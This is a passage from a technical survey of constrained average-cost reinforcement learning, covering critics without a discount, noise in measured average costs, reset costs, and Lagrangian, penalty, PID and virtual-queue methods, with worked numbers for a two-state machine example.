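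The average policy change is 0.2506 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The slowest policy is the new one, for which 1 − λ = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, so σ* = 1/√0.01 = 10. The lemma therefore limits the movement to 0.025, about a tenth of the true value. Zhang and Ross's factor is 1/0.01 = 100, which gives a limit of 0.2506. Their bound is almost exact here because A and B nearly always lead to different states, unlike fast and slow in the machine.

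Multiplying σ* by a fixed number can't repair the lemma. If both probabilities of 0.005 are replaced by x, the true movement is (1 − x)/√(2x) times the allowed movement. This ratio is 9.95 at x = 0.005 and about 100 at x = 0.00005, and it grows without bound as x approaches 0.

The mistake is in the proof of Lemma A.4, the appendix's restatement of Lemma 3.3. The proof first follows Zhang and Ross, including their matrix built from expected travel times. Agnihotri and colleagues then claim that the matrix's largest row sum is at most the sum of (1 − λ)^(−1/2) over the eigenvalues other than 1, divided by the number of states. But the row sum equals κ − 1, which is the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over the same eigenvalues. In the example, the row sum is 100, while their expression gives 10/2 = 5.

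The error matters for constraints because Corollary 3.5 of the same paper uses σ* to bound the change in average cost. Suppose state 1 has a cost of 1 per step and state 2 has a cost of 0. The old policy's average cost is 0.251, the surrogate predicts an increase of 0.125, and the corollary adds a margin of only 0.025, which gives an upper bound of 0.401 on the new average cost. The true new average cost is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.45 the corollary would certify a policy that violates the constraint.

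Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (December 2025), repeats the lemma, the faulty step and the claim that the bound is tighter. Replacing σ* with κ* − 1 makes the lemma and the corollary correct, but the corrected bounds are no tighter than Zhang and Ross's result. ACPO's published guarantee on constraint violations depends on the lemma, but its experimental results don't, because the algorithm never computes σ*.

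## Estimating average costs and training critics without a discount

To predict how an update will change the average cost, a program must estimate the current policy's average cost and each action's cost advantage from a few thousand recorded steps. The estimate of the average cost is the mean of the recorded costs, which is very noisy in a slow process. A critic estimates the advantages, and its training is much like that in discounted methods, with two complications.

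### The Bellman equation without a discount

The cost bias function V of a policy π satisfies

V(s) = E[c(s, a) − J_c(π) + V(s′)],

where a comes from π and s′ is the next state. The excess cost from a state is this step's excess over the average, plus the excess from wherever the process goes next. The discounted version has γ·V(s′) at the end and doesn't subtract the average.

Under its optimal policy, the machine overheats with probability 5/21 × 0.002 + 16/21 × 0.0005 = 0.000857 per step in Cool. The values V(Cool) = −105 and V(Hot) = 245 satisfy the equation. In Cool, for example, a step costs 0.3 less than the average, and the chance of overheating adds 0.000857 × 350 = 0.3, so the two cancel.

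The values 0 and 350 also satisfy the equation, as do 1,000 and 1,350, because adding a constant to every state's value changes both sides equally. This doesn't affect advantages, which depend only on differences between state values. If a unique solution is needed, fixing the value of one state is enough. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) does this by setting the value of an anchor state to zero.

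The free constant becomes a problem when the estimate of the average is wrong, because the equation then has no solution. If the program subtracts 0.29 instead of 0.3, each pass over the states eventually adds another 0.01 to every value, without limit. With a discount, the resulting error in the values would level off at 0.01/(1 − γ). According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Ma and colleagues had to deal with "value drift" when they extended PPO to average rewards in 2021.

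The other complication is that the equation no longer gives a contraction. Without a discount, each update leaves an error unchanged if it is the same in every state. *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic* (Satheesh, Barman and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a cause of unstable critics, and adds that in a constrained problem the errors of the actor, the critic and the multiplier can compound until training diverges.

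Errors in the value differences between states still shrink if the process mixes. For the machine's optimal policy, the error in V(Hot) − V(Cool) falls by 1/350 per pass and halves in about 242 passes. At γ = 0.9999, the discount alone guarantees only that the error halves within about 6,900 passes. Xu and colleagues prove a contraction of this kind for a harder problem, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a known set. They measure errors with a semi-norm that is zero for constant functions. Their proof assumes ergodicity, so the contraction comes from mixing rather than from a discount.

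### The on-policy recipe

On-policy methods use only data from the current policy. Zhang and Ross give a recipe for rewards, which Agnihotri and colleagues also apply to costs:

1. Run the current policy for N steps without letting the task end. Zhang and Ross use batches of 5,000 steps, and Agnihotri and colleagues use 2,500.
2. Take the mean of the recorded costs as the estimate Ĵ_c.
3. For each step, compute the temporal-difference error δ_t = c_t − Ĵ_c + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), using the critic's current values.
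4. Estimate the advantage as Â_t = δ_t + w·δ_{t+1} + w²·δ_{t+2} + …, up to the end of the batch.
5. Train the critic to output V(s_t) + Â_t, computed with its old values.

Step 4 is generalized advantage estimation with γ removed. Schulman and colleagues introduced the method for discounted sums. Papers usually write λ for the weight w, but here λ is the multiplier. At w = 0, the estimate relies on the critic for everything after the first step, so it has little noise but includes the critic's errors. At w = 1, it adds up the recorded excess costs to the end of the batch, which is much noisier. Both papers use w = 0.95 for rewards and costs.

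Unlike a discount factor, the weight w does not bias the advantage estimate when the critic is exact, because every later δ then has an expected value of zero. If the critic is untrained and gives every state the same value, the estimate becomes a discounted sum, and a weight of 0.95 gives it an effective horizon of 20 steps. Under the machine's optimal policy, overheating would then appear to add about 18 to the total cost instead of 350. Early in training, an average-cost method can therefore underestimate delayed costs as much as a discounted one does, until the critic has learned them.

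Zhang and Ross point out that setting γ = 1 in ordinary TRPO code doesn't give the same algorithm. The code also has to subtract the average, or the critic's targets keep growing.

The reward and each cost need their own average and their own critic. A single critic for the reward minus λ times the cost would be enough to choose actions only while the multiplier λ stayed fixed. Its values would go out of date whenever λ changed, and it wouldn't provide the separate cost advantages that the surrogate needs. Satheesh and colleagues also keep separate neural critics, but they learn each average by gradient steps alongside its critic and use Multi-Level Monte Carlo, a sampling scheme, to reduce the bias from correlated steps.

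Normalizing advantages is common but needs care with costs. Agnihotri and colleagues subtract the batch mean from the reward and cost advantages and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean helps because it removes the shift caused by an error in Ĵ_c. An error of 0.1, for example, shifts nearly every advantage by 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless for the reward if only the direction of the update matters. However, the surrogate adds the cost advantage to an average cost and compares the sum with the threshold, so the scale of the cost advantage matters. For the machine's optimal policy with an exact critic, the standard deviation is about 39, so the predicted change in cost would be about 39 times too small unless the program restored the scale first.

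### How noisy a measured average is

The Bellman equation also shows how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one. With the exact bias function and the true average in δ, each cost is

c_t = J_c(π) + δ_t + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}).

When we average over T steps, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last:

measured average − J_c(π) = (δ₀ + … + δ_{T−1})/T + (V(s₀) − V(s_T))/T.

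Each δ has an expected value of zero whatever happened before it, so the δs are uncorrelated and their variances add. The last term shrinks faster than the first. For a long batch, then,

standard error ≈ √(σ²/T),

where σ², the asymptotic variance, is the variance of δ. For the machine this works out to

σ² = h(1 − h) · (2 − a − b)/(a + b),

with a and b the chances of overheating and cooling, and h the share of time in Hot. Under the optimal policy, σ² = 0.21 × 699 ≈ 147. The 0.21 is what the variance would be if every step were independent, and the 699 means that it takes 699 consecutive steps to provide as much information as one independent observation.

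A batch of 2,500 steps is therefore equivalent to fewer than four independent observations. The formula gives a standard error of 0.24, and the exact value for a batch that starts from the stationary distribution is 0.22. The last column of the table gives the chance that the cost measured over a 2,500-step batch starting in Cool is above the threshold of 0.3.

| Policy | True average cost | σ² | Standard error, 2,500 steps | Steps for a standard error of 0.01 | Chance of measuring above 0.3 |
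|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.200 | 128 | 0.23 | 1.3 million | 22% |
| Optimal | 0.300 | 147 | 0.24 | 1.5 million | 38% |
| Always fast | 0.500 | 125 | 0.22 | 1.2 million | 75% |

Judged on a single batch, the always-fast policy would wrongly pass a quarter of the time, and the always-slow policy would wrongly fail about as often. Under the optimal policy, 12% of the batches contain no overheating, so their measured cost is zero.

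Starting every batch in Cool also biases the measurement. The term with V(s₀) lowers the expected result by 105/2,500, or 0.042, under the optimal policy. Starting each batch where the last one stopped avoids most of this bias, but the noise remains.

Any rule that raises a penalty when the measured cost is above the threshold, and lowers it otherwise, will mostly react to noise here. Longer batches help slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many steps. Measuring one policy's average cost with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 15% of the 10 million steps in one of Zhang and Ross's training runs. Averaging over many recent batches needs no extra steps, but those batches come from older policies, so the estimate lags behind the current policy's cost. Changing the penalty by very small amounts has much the same effect, including the lag. A safety margin of two standard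 errors would be 0.48, which is more than the threshold.

A good critic doesn't reduce the noise in the average cost estimate either. If we add V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) to each recorded cost, the added terms cancel in the average, except at the two ends. A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. If it did, it could use the expected value of V(s′) instead of the recorded one, and with an exact critic each term would then equal J_c(π) with no noise.

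The noise comes more from slow mixing than from the cost itself. If every transition probability in the machine were 100 times larger, the average costs would stay the same, but 2,500 steps would give a standard error of 0.022.

### Restarts and reset costs

The recipe assumes a task that never ends, but many simulated robot tasks end when the robot falls. An average can't handle this directly because, as Hisaki and Ono (2024) explain in *RVI-SAC*, the agent earns zero forever after the end, so its long-run average reward is zero however well it did before. The usual solution, which Zhang and Ross used in their robot experiments, is to restart after a fall and subtract a reset cost from the reward. Their standard reset cost was 100. Other values they tried made little difference except on Humanoid, where 200 and 500 reduced performance, though it stayed above that of discounted TRPO.

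Those experiments had no cost constraint. With one, a restart can let the agent leave a costly state with little loss of reward. Suppose the machine has an emergency stop that works only in Hot. It ends the run, and the simulator restarts the machine in Cool on the next step and subtracts a reset cost of 100 from the reward. An agent can then always run fast and press the stop as soon as the machine overheats. On average, each cycle takes 500 steps in Cool and one in Hot, earns a reward of 1,000 − 100 = 900 and incurs a cost of 1. The average reward per step is 900/501 = 1.80, and the average cost is 1/501 = 0.002. Without the stop, the best feasible policy has an average reward of 0.867.

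This policy easily satisfies the constraint in the simulator, which counts a restart as taking no time. In a real plant, someone might have to spend a day restarting the machine. The reset cost would have to exceed about 665 to make stopping unattractive, because at the optimal multiplier of 2/3, the value of being Hot is 667 lower than the value of being Cool.

Adding the 100 to the constrained cost instead of subtracting it from the reward doesn't solve the problem. The average cost becomes 101/501 = 0.20, still under the 0.3 threshold, and the policy now earns 2.00. Moving the 100 also changes what the threshold means, since it now limits a mixture of restarts and time spent Hot.

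A cleaner approach is to treat restarts as a second cost, equal to 1 at each restart and 0 otherwise, with its own threshold. The reset cost is then the multiplier for that constraint. Hisaki and Ono do essentially this, with the designer setting how often restarts may happen and the algorithm adjusting the reset cost to match. A permitted frequency is easier to choose than a penalty because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But the reset cost then depends on a measured average of rare events, which is noisy.

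### Tracking the average with old data

On-policy methods discard each batch after an update or two. Off-policy methods store steps from many earlier policies in a replay buffer and reuse them, so they usually need fewer new steps. But the mean cost in the buffer reflects a mixture of old policies, so an off-policy average-cost method has to estimate the current policy's average cost some other way.

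Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced, uses the temporal-difference error for this. Q(s, a) is the bias function with the first action specified. After a step with reward r, the algorithm computes

δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

then moves both Q(s, a) and the average estimate R̄ a small distance in proportion to δ. If R̄ is too low, the errors tend to be positive and push it up. For evaluating a fixed policy from another policy's data, the paper describes its related method, Differential TD-learning, as the first proved to converge to the true average reward without a model of the process.

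RVI Q-learning, an older method, replaces the separate estimate R̄ with f(Q), a number computed from the values themselves, such as the value of one chosen state and action. Because the Bellman equation leaves a constant free, it has many solutions, and the algorithm converges to the one for which f(Q) equals the average reward. On a queueing task, Wan, Naik and Sutton found that the performance of RVI Q-learning varied significantly with the choice of f.

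Researchers have extended both ideas to neural networks. *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search* (Saxena, Khastagir and colleagues, 2023) presents ARO-DDPG, which Hisaki and Ono describe as based on differential Q-learning. It outperformed on-policy average-reward methods on MuJoCo tasks. Hisaki and Ono's RVI-SAC combines RVI Q-learning with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions random. They compute f(Q) as the mean of the highest Q-values over a random sample from the buffer. They then smooth this estimate, because its noise enters every training target and can feed back into the Q-values. They report results competitive with ARO-DDPG and with discounted SAC at various discount factors.

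*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* instead updates the average from sampled rewards, according to Rojas and Lee. It reports better average rewards than ARO-DDPG, ATRPO and the average-reward version of PPO. On a swimming robot task, discounted SAC succeeded only after careful tuning of γ. The average that the method maximizes includes the bonus for randomness. A cost critic built the same way would have to leave the bonus out, because the threshold applies to the average cost alone.

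The instability that Rojas and Lee found in deep differential Q-learning arises because two definitions of the temporal-difference error give different values. The explicit error is the training target minus the current prediction, as in the formula for δ above. The implicit error is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when values are stored in a table. For a linear approximation trained on one transition at a time, the implicit error is the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector, so they usually differ. On Breakout, the difference was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million.

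The convergence proof for differential Q-learning relies on the implicit error, while deep learning code normally uses the explicit one. The difference between the two enters R̄ at every update and accumulates, which can make R̄ diverge. Using the implicit error reduces this problem, and it also improved early performance on Breakout. Rojas and Lee also tested reward centering on the Atari game Pong, where the implicit error again gave better scores, but the explicit error was also stable.

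A moderately wrong estimate of the average reward may do little damage, because it shifts all the values together. But the program compares the average cost with the threshold, so an estimate that drifts can make an infeasible policy look feasible. A cost critic also has to evaluate the current policy instead of looking for the best one, so it needs the next action from that policy and can't use Q-learning's maximum over next actions.

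None of these off-policy methods supports a threshold on an arbitrary cost. RVI-SAC comes closest by controlling how often the task restarts, which is an average cost constraint on that event. The same approach could in principle handle other costs, with a separate critic for each, but the average it estimates from old data would still need to be checked against new steps from the current policy.

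## Enforcing the threshold with Lagrange multipliers or penalties

Most constrained software turns the measured average cost into a price. It subtracts a multiplier λ times the cost from the reward, trains the policy on the result, and adjusts λ when the cost is too high or too low. Each round has two parts:

1. Improve the policy π on J_r(π) − λ·J_c(π).
2. Measure the average cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − l)), where η is a step size.

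This method is usually called dual ascent, although with the signs used here the λ update descends the dual function D(λ). A penalty method replaces that update with a fixed formula that sets λ from the current cost.

### Dual ascent on the machine

Suppose the first part always finds the best policy for the current λ and all costs are exact. Start with λ = 0 and η = 0.1. The best policy is always fast, and its cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.02 per round. After 34 rounds λ is 0.68, above the value of 2/3 at which fast and slow tie, so the policy switches to always slow. Its cost of 0.2 lowers λ by 0.01 per round, to 0.67 and then 0.66, and the policy switches back. From then on, the policy repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow rounds.

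A smaller η keeps λ closer to 2/3, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes. No round produces a policy with a cost of 0.3. Only the average over a cycle has that cost, (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3, with an average reward of 13/15.

More generally, each round raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so the total excess over K rounds is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/η. In the example, this total is about 6.7, nearly all of it from the first 34 rounds, so the average excess falls to 0.01 after 670 rounds. But if training stops at an arbitrary round, there is a one-in-three chance that the resulting policy breaks the threshold.

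Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a fixed multiplier is even less useful. An agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. The optimal policy picks each available action with probability 1/2. Unless both multipliers equal 1, some policy that breaks a constraint maximizes the Lagrangian. If both equal 1, every policy gives the same Lagrangian value, so even the correct multipliers don't identify which policy to use.

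They also suggest averaging the policies from all rounds, and write that this average has the same long-run behavior as the sequence. For the machine, averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that chooses fast one time in three, which breaks the threshold, as the exact solution showed. Averaging is harder still with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their policies, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing every network is impractical.

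### Slow policies and late measurements

A neural actor takes only a few gradient steps toward the best response each round, so it is still adapting to an old λ when λ changes again.

A simplified version of the machine shows the effect. Let w be the weight on the always-fast policy in a mix with the always-slow policy. The average cost is then 0.2 + 0.3w, and the optimum is w = 1/3, where the cost meets the threshold of 0.3. The slope of the Lagrangian in w is 0.2 − 0.3λ. Suppose each update moves w by 0.1 times this slope and λ by 0.1 times the excess cost. If the policy starts out optimal but λ starts at 0.5, the cost swings between 0.25 and 0.35 indefinitely, with a period of about 209 updates. Whenever the cost returns to 0.3, λ is at its highest or lowest point, so the policy keeps moving past the threshold.

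*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these swings using control theory. The multiplier adds up past excesses, which makes dual ascent an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots. The paper builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the curvature of the Lagrangian damps the swings. The machine's Lagrangian is linear in w, so it has no curvature to damp them.

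Delays in measuring the cost make the swings grow. If the measured cost is five updates old, each swing is about 60% larger than the last, until the policy is always fast or always slow. Averaging over many batches reduces noise but makes the measurement older. Without averaging, the standard error of a 2,500-step batch is about 0.22, which moves λ by 0.022 per round, while the true excess cost of the always-fast policy moves it by only 0.02.

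Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the lag in their three-place example. One multiplier passed the switching value around rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about rollout 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violation larger.

Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for the reward and the cost, because a single critic for the reward minus λ times the cost would add its own lag. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause destructively large updates.

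That protection matters most when the threshold is zero. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that a nonnegative cost can never go below that threshold, so λ can rise but never fall. The gradients grow with λ, and training becomes unstable.

### When the network can't represent the best policy

Strong duality holds for the machine because the operator can choose any probability of running fast. If only the two deterministic policies are available, the dual value is still 13/15, or about 0.867, but the best feasible policy earns 0.8. This leaves a duality gap of about 0.067 that no multiplier can close.

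Bai and colleagues state that under average costs, strong duality does not hold in general for a parameterized class of policies. They can still bound the optimal multiplier of the restricted problem. The best-known bound on the gap itself is in Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, which covers discounted sums. It assumes bounded rewards and costs, a policy with some slack, and a network that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences. The value of the network's dual problem is then below the unrestricted optimum by at most

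(B_r + λ·B_c) · ε/(1 − γ).

B_r and B_c are the largest absolute reward and cost per step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter threshold.

Paternain and colleagues state this bound for ordinary discounted sums, but it is correct only for normalized ones. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state for good, the constraint never binds, and the network can't reduce the probability of leaving below 0.001 per step. Then ε is 0.002, and at γ = 0.99 the theorem bounds the loss at 0.2. The best possible sum is 100 and the network's best is 91, so the actual loss is 9. Their Lemma 1 compares normalized occupation measures, and the theorem omits the division by 1 − γ that converts these back into sums.

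Even the corrected bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1. For averages in an ergodic process, the same argument works with Zhang and Ross's bound on how far the stationary distribution can move. It replaces 1/(1 − γ) with κ*, the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy, and gives

(B_r + λ·B_c) · κ* · ε.

For the machine, the bound is (2 + 2/3) × 401 × ε, so guaranteeing a gap under 0.01 would require the network to match action probabilities to within about 0.00001. The bound is very pessimistic, for the same reason as the bounds on policy updates.

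The assumption about the network can also fail. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't split its probability between two widely separated actions, though a constrained optimum may require it. In their test on a grid, an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with probability 99%. The duality gap practically vanished when they solved for the best response exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per round, and grew when they forced neighboring cells to share a policy. With the coarsest grouping, the agent didn't learn a successful policy.

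Strong duality can fail even for unrestricted policies when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025) require a policy to meet its thresholds under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. The achievable occupation measures may then not form a convex set, so strong duality isn't guaranteed even if some policy meets the thresholds with slack.

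### Penalties on the average cost

A penalty method trains the policy on the average reward minus a function of the average cost x. The machine is a convenient test because its average reward is (2/3)(1 + x) under every stationary policy, with x between 0.2 and 0.5. Each extra unit of average cost therefore adds 2/3 to the average reward, and the policy settles where the penalty's slope equals 2/3, if such a point exists.

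A **fixed-weight penalty, w·x,** uses a multiplier w that never changes. Any weight above the optimal multiplier gives a feasible policy, usually with a lower reward than necessary. A designer has to train policies with several weights and compare their costs. Errors in the measured average don't disturb the training, but they can make the designer choose the wrong policy.

The **quadratic penalty** is (ρ/2)·max(0, x − l)². Its slope is zero at the threshold, so the policy's cost always exceeds a binding threshold, by the optimal multiplier divided by ρ. The machine's cost is 0.367 with ρ = 10 and 0.307 with ρ = 100. Raising ρ reduces the violation but makes the penalty's slope more sensitive to errors in the measured cost.

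**The hinge penalty**, w·max(0, x − l), is zero up to the threshold l and rises linearly above it. If strong duality holds and w is larger than the optimal multiplier, the best penalized policy is also the best feasible one, so textbooks call this an exact penalty. For the machine, any w above 2/3 makes a cost of 0.3 the unique optimum, which no fixed multiplier does. The optimal multiplier is unknown, but the Slater condition gives an upper bound on it, which is 20 for the machine.

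The **log-barrier** penalty, −μ·log(l − x), goes to infinity as the cost x approaches the threshold l from below, so the solution is always feasible. The machine's cost is 0.3 − 1.5μ, or 0.285 for μ = 0.01, and its reward is exactly μ below the optimum. Training usually starts with a large μ and reduces it gradually. The barrier is undefined for infeasible policies, so training can't start from the always-fast policy.

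Noise changes this ranking. If the program calculates the price from one 2,500-step batch that starts in Cool, and the advantages are otherwise correct, the policy responds to the average price over many batches.

| Penalty | Average cost with exact measurements | Average cost with 2,500-step measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ρ = 10 | 0.367 | about 0.30 |
| Quadratic, ρ = 100 | 0.307 | 0.20 |
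| Hinge, w = 1 | 0.300 | about 0.45 |
| Hinge, w = 5 | 0.300 | 0.20 |
| Log-barrier, μ = 0.01 | 0.285 | undefined in about a third of batches |

The hinge penalty is no longer exact because the program applies the weight w only when the measured cost is above 0.3. Under the optimal policy this happens in 38% of batches, so the average weight is 0.38w instead of w. A weight of about 1.75 would happen to give the right policy, while the theoretically safe weight of 20 gives the always-slow policy. The quadratic penalty with ρ = 10 ends up near the threshold by luck. It penalizes random excesses but not random shortfalls, which roughly cancels the constraint violation that a quadratic penalty normally allows.

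The barrier is affected most, because its penalty is enormous when the measured cost is just under 0.3 and undefined when it is above 0.3. Stooke and colleagues make the same objection to interior-point methods, which use such barriers. These methods usually assume that policies are feasible throughout, which is doubtful when starting weights are random or costs are noisy.

Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues use another form, designed for average costs. They minimize whichever is larger, the main objective divided by a weight or the worst constraint violation plus a margin ζ. Without the margin, the solution can break the constraint, because the two quantities become equal while the violation is still positive. If we rescale the machine's forgone reward to lie between 0 and 1, a weight of 10 gives a cost of 0.355 and a weight of 100 gives 0.306. The margin removes the remaining violation. Their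 guarantees are theoretical and don't depend on strong duality.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues (2020) kept the multiplier but changed how it responds to the cost. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess cost. I is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces the method to dual ascent. The proportional term, K_P·Δ, lowers the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to fall, which damps oscillations. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing toward the threshold.

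In the simplified machine with K_I = 0.1, a proportional gain of 1 makes each swing 39% as large as the previous one, and a gain of about 6.7 eliminates the swings. But the proportional term also passes noise straight into λ. With 2,500-step batches, a gain of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22 to λ, which should be 0.67, and a gain of 6.7 adds about 1.5. The derivative term reacts to random increases but not decreases. If the noise is roughly normal, a derivative gain of 1 therefore raises the average λ by about 0.12 even when the true cost is constant, and the integral term has to compensate. Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to both terms, which adds some delay.

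Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. With dual ascent, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 per episode. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also suppressed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then almost identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, a change that otherwise requires retuning every gain.

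These tests used the undiscounted cost of 1,000-step episodes, which can differ greatly from a long-run average. If a controller held the machine's mean cost over 1,000 steps from Cool at exactly 0.3, it would settle on a policy that chooses fast with a probability of about 0.62. The long-run average cost of that policy is 0.42.

Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers after considerable tuning. On one driving task, both earned a mean reward of 2.91, with mean costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for ordinary multipliers. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of gains on a task with multiple constraints, and costs tracked the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range around K_I = 0.001. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates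 outside disturbances and compensates for them. This method includes PID and dual ascent as special cases, and the paper reports less oscillation in simulation.

### Augmented Lagrangians and smoothed multipliers

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For an average cost, the policy maximizes

J_r(π) − (1/(2ρ)) · max(0, λ + ρ·(J_c(π) − l))²,

and λ then becomes max(0, λ + ρ·(J_c(π) − l)). The price of an extra unit of cost is the new λ, so it rises as the policy becomes more costly, and the policy can settle at an intermediate point. With ρ = 10 and exact best responses, the machine needs two rounds. Starting from λ = 0, the first policy has a cost of 0.367, which sets λ to exactly 2/3. The second has a cost of 0.3 and runs fast with probability 5/21. Dual ascent never finds this policy.

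The method's advantage shrinks when costs are noisy. The multiplier applied to the cost includes ρ times the measured excess, so ρ = 10 adds noise of about 2.2 to it in each batch. When the policy moves in small steps, the method behaves much like a PID controller without the derivative term.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, handle constraints that must hold in every state by using a second network to output a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. Ordinary dual ascent makes such a network oscillate badly, because raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in similar but safe ones. They therefore calculate a target for each multiplier from the augmented Lagrangian and train the network to match it. They report more stable training and better returns and safety than earlier methods.

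In a unichain process, the long-run average cost is the same from every starting state, so a single multiplier can replace the network. The quadratic term can still be used, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed and analyzed the method for discounted problems.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum permitted value as the cost crosses the threshold, even when costs are exact. Their replacement adds a quadratic term in λ and uses two costs, the ordinary mean and a mean that gives more weight to trajectories with high penalized returns. The multiplier then changes smoothly and can become positive before the policy breaks the constraint.

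The smoothing introduces a parameter, β, that affects the final cost. If we apply the rule to the machine's averages and weight all trajectories equally, it becomes λ = β·(2·J_c − l), with a minimum of zero. The policy settles at λ = 2/3, which gives a cost of 0.3 only if β is about 2.2. Doubling β lowers the cost to 0.225. For discounted costs, Yu, Song and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimum, but only for a β calculated from the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand. In tests on HASARD, a benchmark with first-person visual input, the PPO version earned more than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its mean cost within budget.

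### Multipliers as part of the state, and virtual queues

Dual ascent meets the cost threshold on average over its rounds, so another option is to keep running it after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs, using randomly sampled values of λ. Once the policy is deployed, the program keeps updating λ from the observed costs, and the policy's behavior changes with λ.

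The trained policy runs the machine fast when λ is below 2/3 and slow when it is above. Suppose the program adds 0.0001 times the excess cost to λ at every step. Spending 500 steps in Hot raises λ by 0.035, after which the machine runs slow until enough low-cost steps have brought λ back down. The average cost converges to 0.3 along almost every run, and the average reward to 13/15. This satisfies the per-run constraint, unlike choosing between the two policies by coin toss.

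Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version for average rewards. The run meets its constraints with probability one, and its expected average reward is within η·B²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible excess in a single step. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with slack, that an exact best response is available for every λ, and that cost measurements over each period between updates are unbiased. A variant of the theorem replaces the last assumption with a suitable choice of period. The guarantee applies to the whole run, so it no longer holds if λ is frozen at any point. The deployed system must also be able to observe its costs.

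In a test of the method, an agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps, every run met all four requirements. The test used a weighted sum of kernels instead of a deep network. It also had no separate reward to maximize, so it provides little evidence about how much reward the method gives up.

Engineers who control communication networks use nearly the same device, under the name "virtual queue". The program keeps a number Q and updates it at each step:

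Q ← max(0, Q + c − l).

Each step adds its cost to the queue Q and removes up to the threshold l. After T steps from an empty queue, the average cost is at most l + Q/T, so the long-run average meets the threshold if Q grows more slowly than T. If the previous method updated λ at every step, λ would equal ηQ.

Network controllers often choose the action that maximizes the immediate reward minus Q times the immediate cost. This rule fails for the machine because running fast has no immediate cost. The controller therefore always runs it fast, and Q grows by 0.2 per step on average. The policy has to take the queue as an input and account for later costs, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method.

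Yu, Bae and Lee store a similar tally in the state but let it go negative, so the agent keeps credit for low-cost steps. Their penalty weight is zero while the tally is negative, then rises in proportion to it up to a fixed maximum. This cap keeps the modified reward bounded, which a plain quadratic penalty on the tally wouldn't do. Because the tally is part of the state, the modified reward function stays the same throughout training, whereas updating a multiplier would change it. The method is practical only for small tables because the number of calculations over T steps grows as T^2.5, which is 10^15 for a million steps, before counting states and actions.

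Other methods track the cost of a single episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes the reward once that cost exceeds the limit, using versions of DQN and SAC. *Saute RL* is similar but aims to satisfy the constraint in almost every episode. On the driving task above, it cut the mean cost to 0.22, with a reward of 2.81. An unending run would eventually exhaust any fixed budget, so these methods would have to add l to the budget at every step to enforce an average.

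| Method | Constraint in the theory or tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
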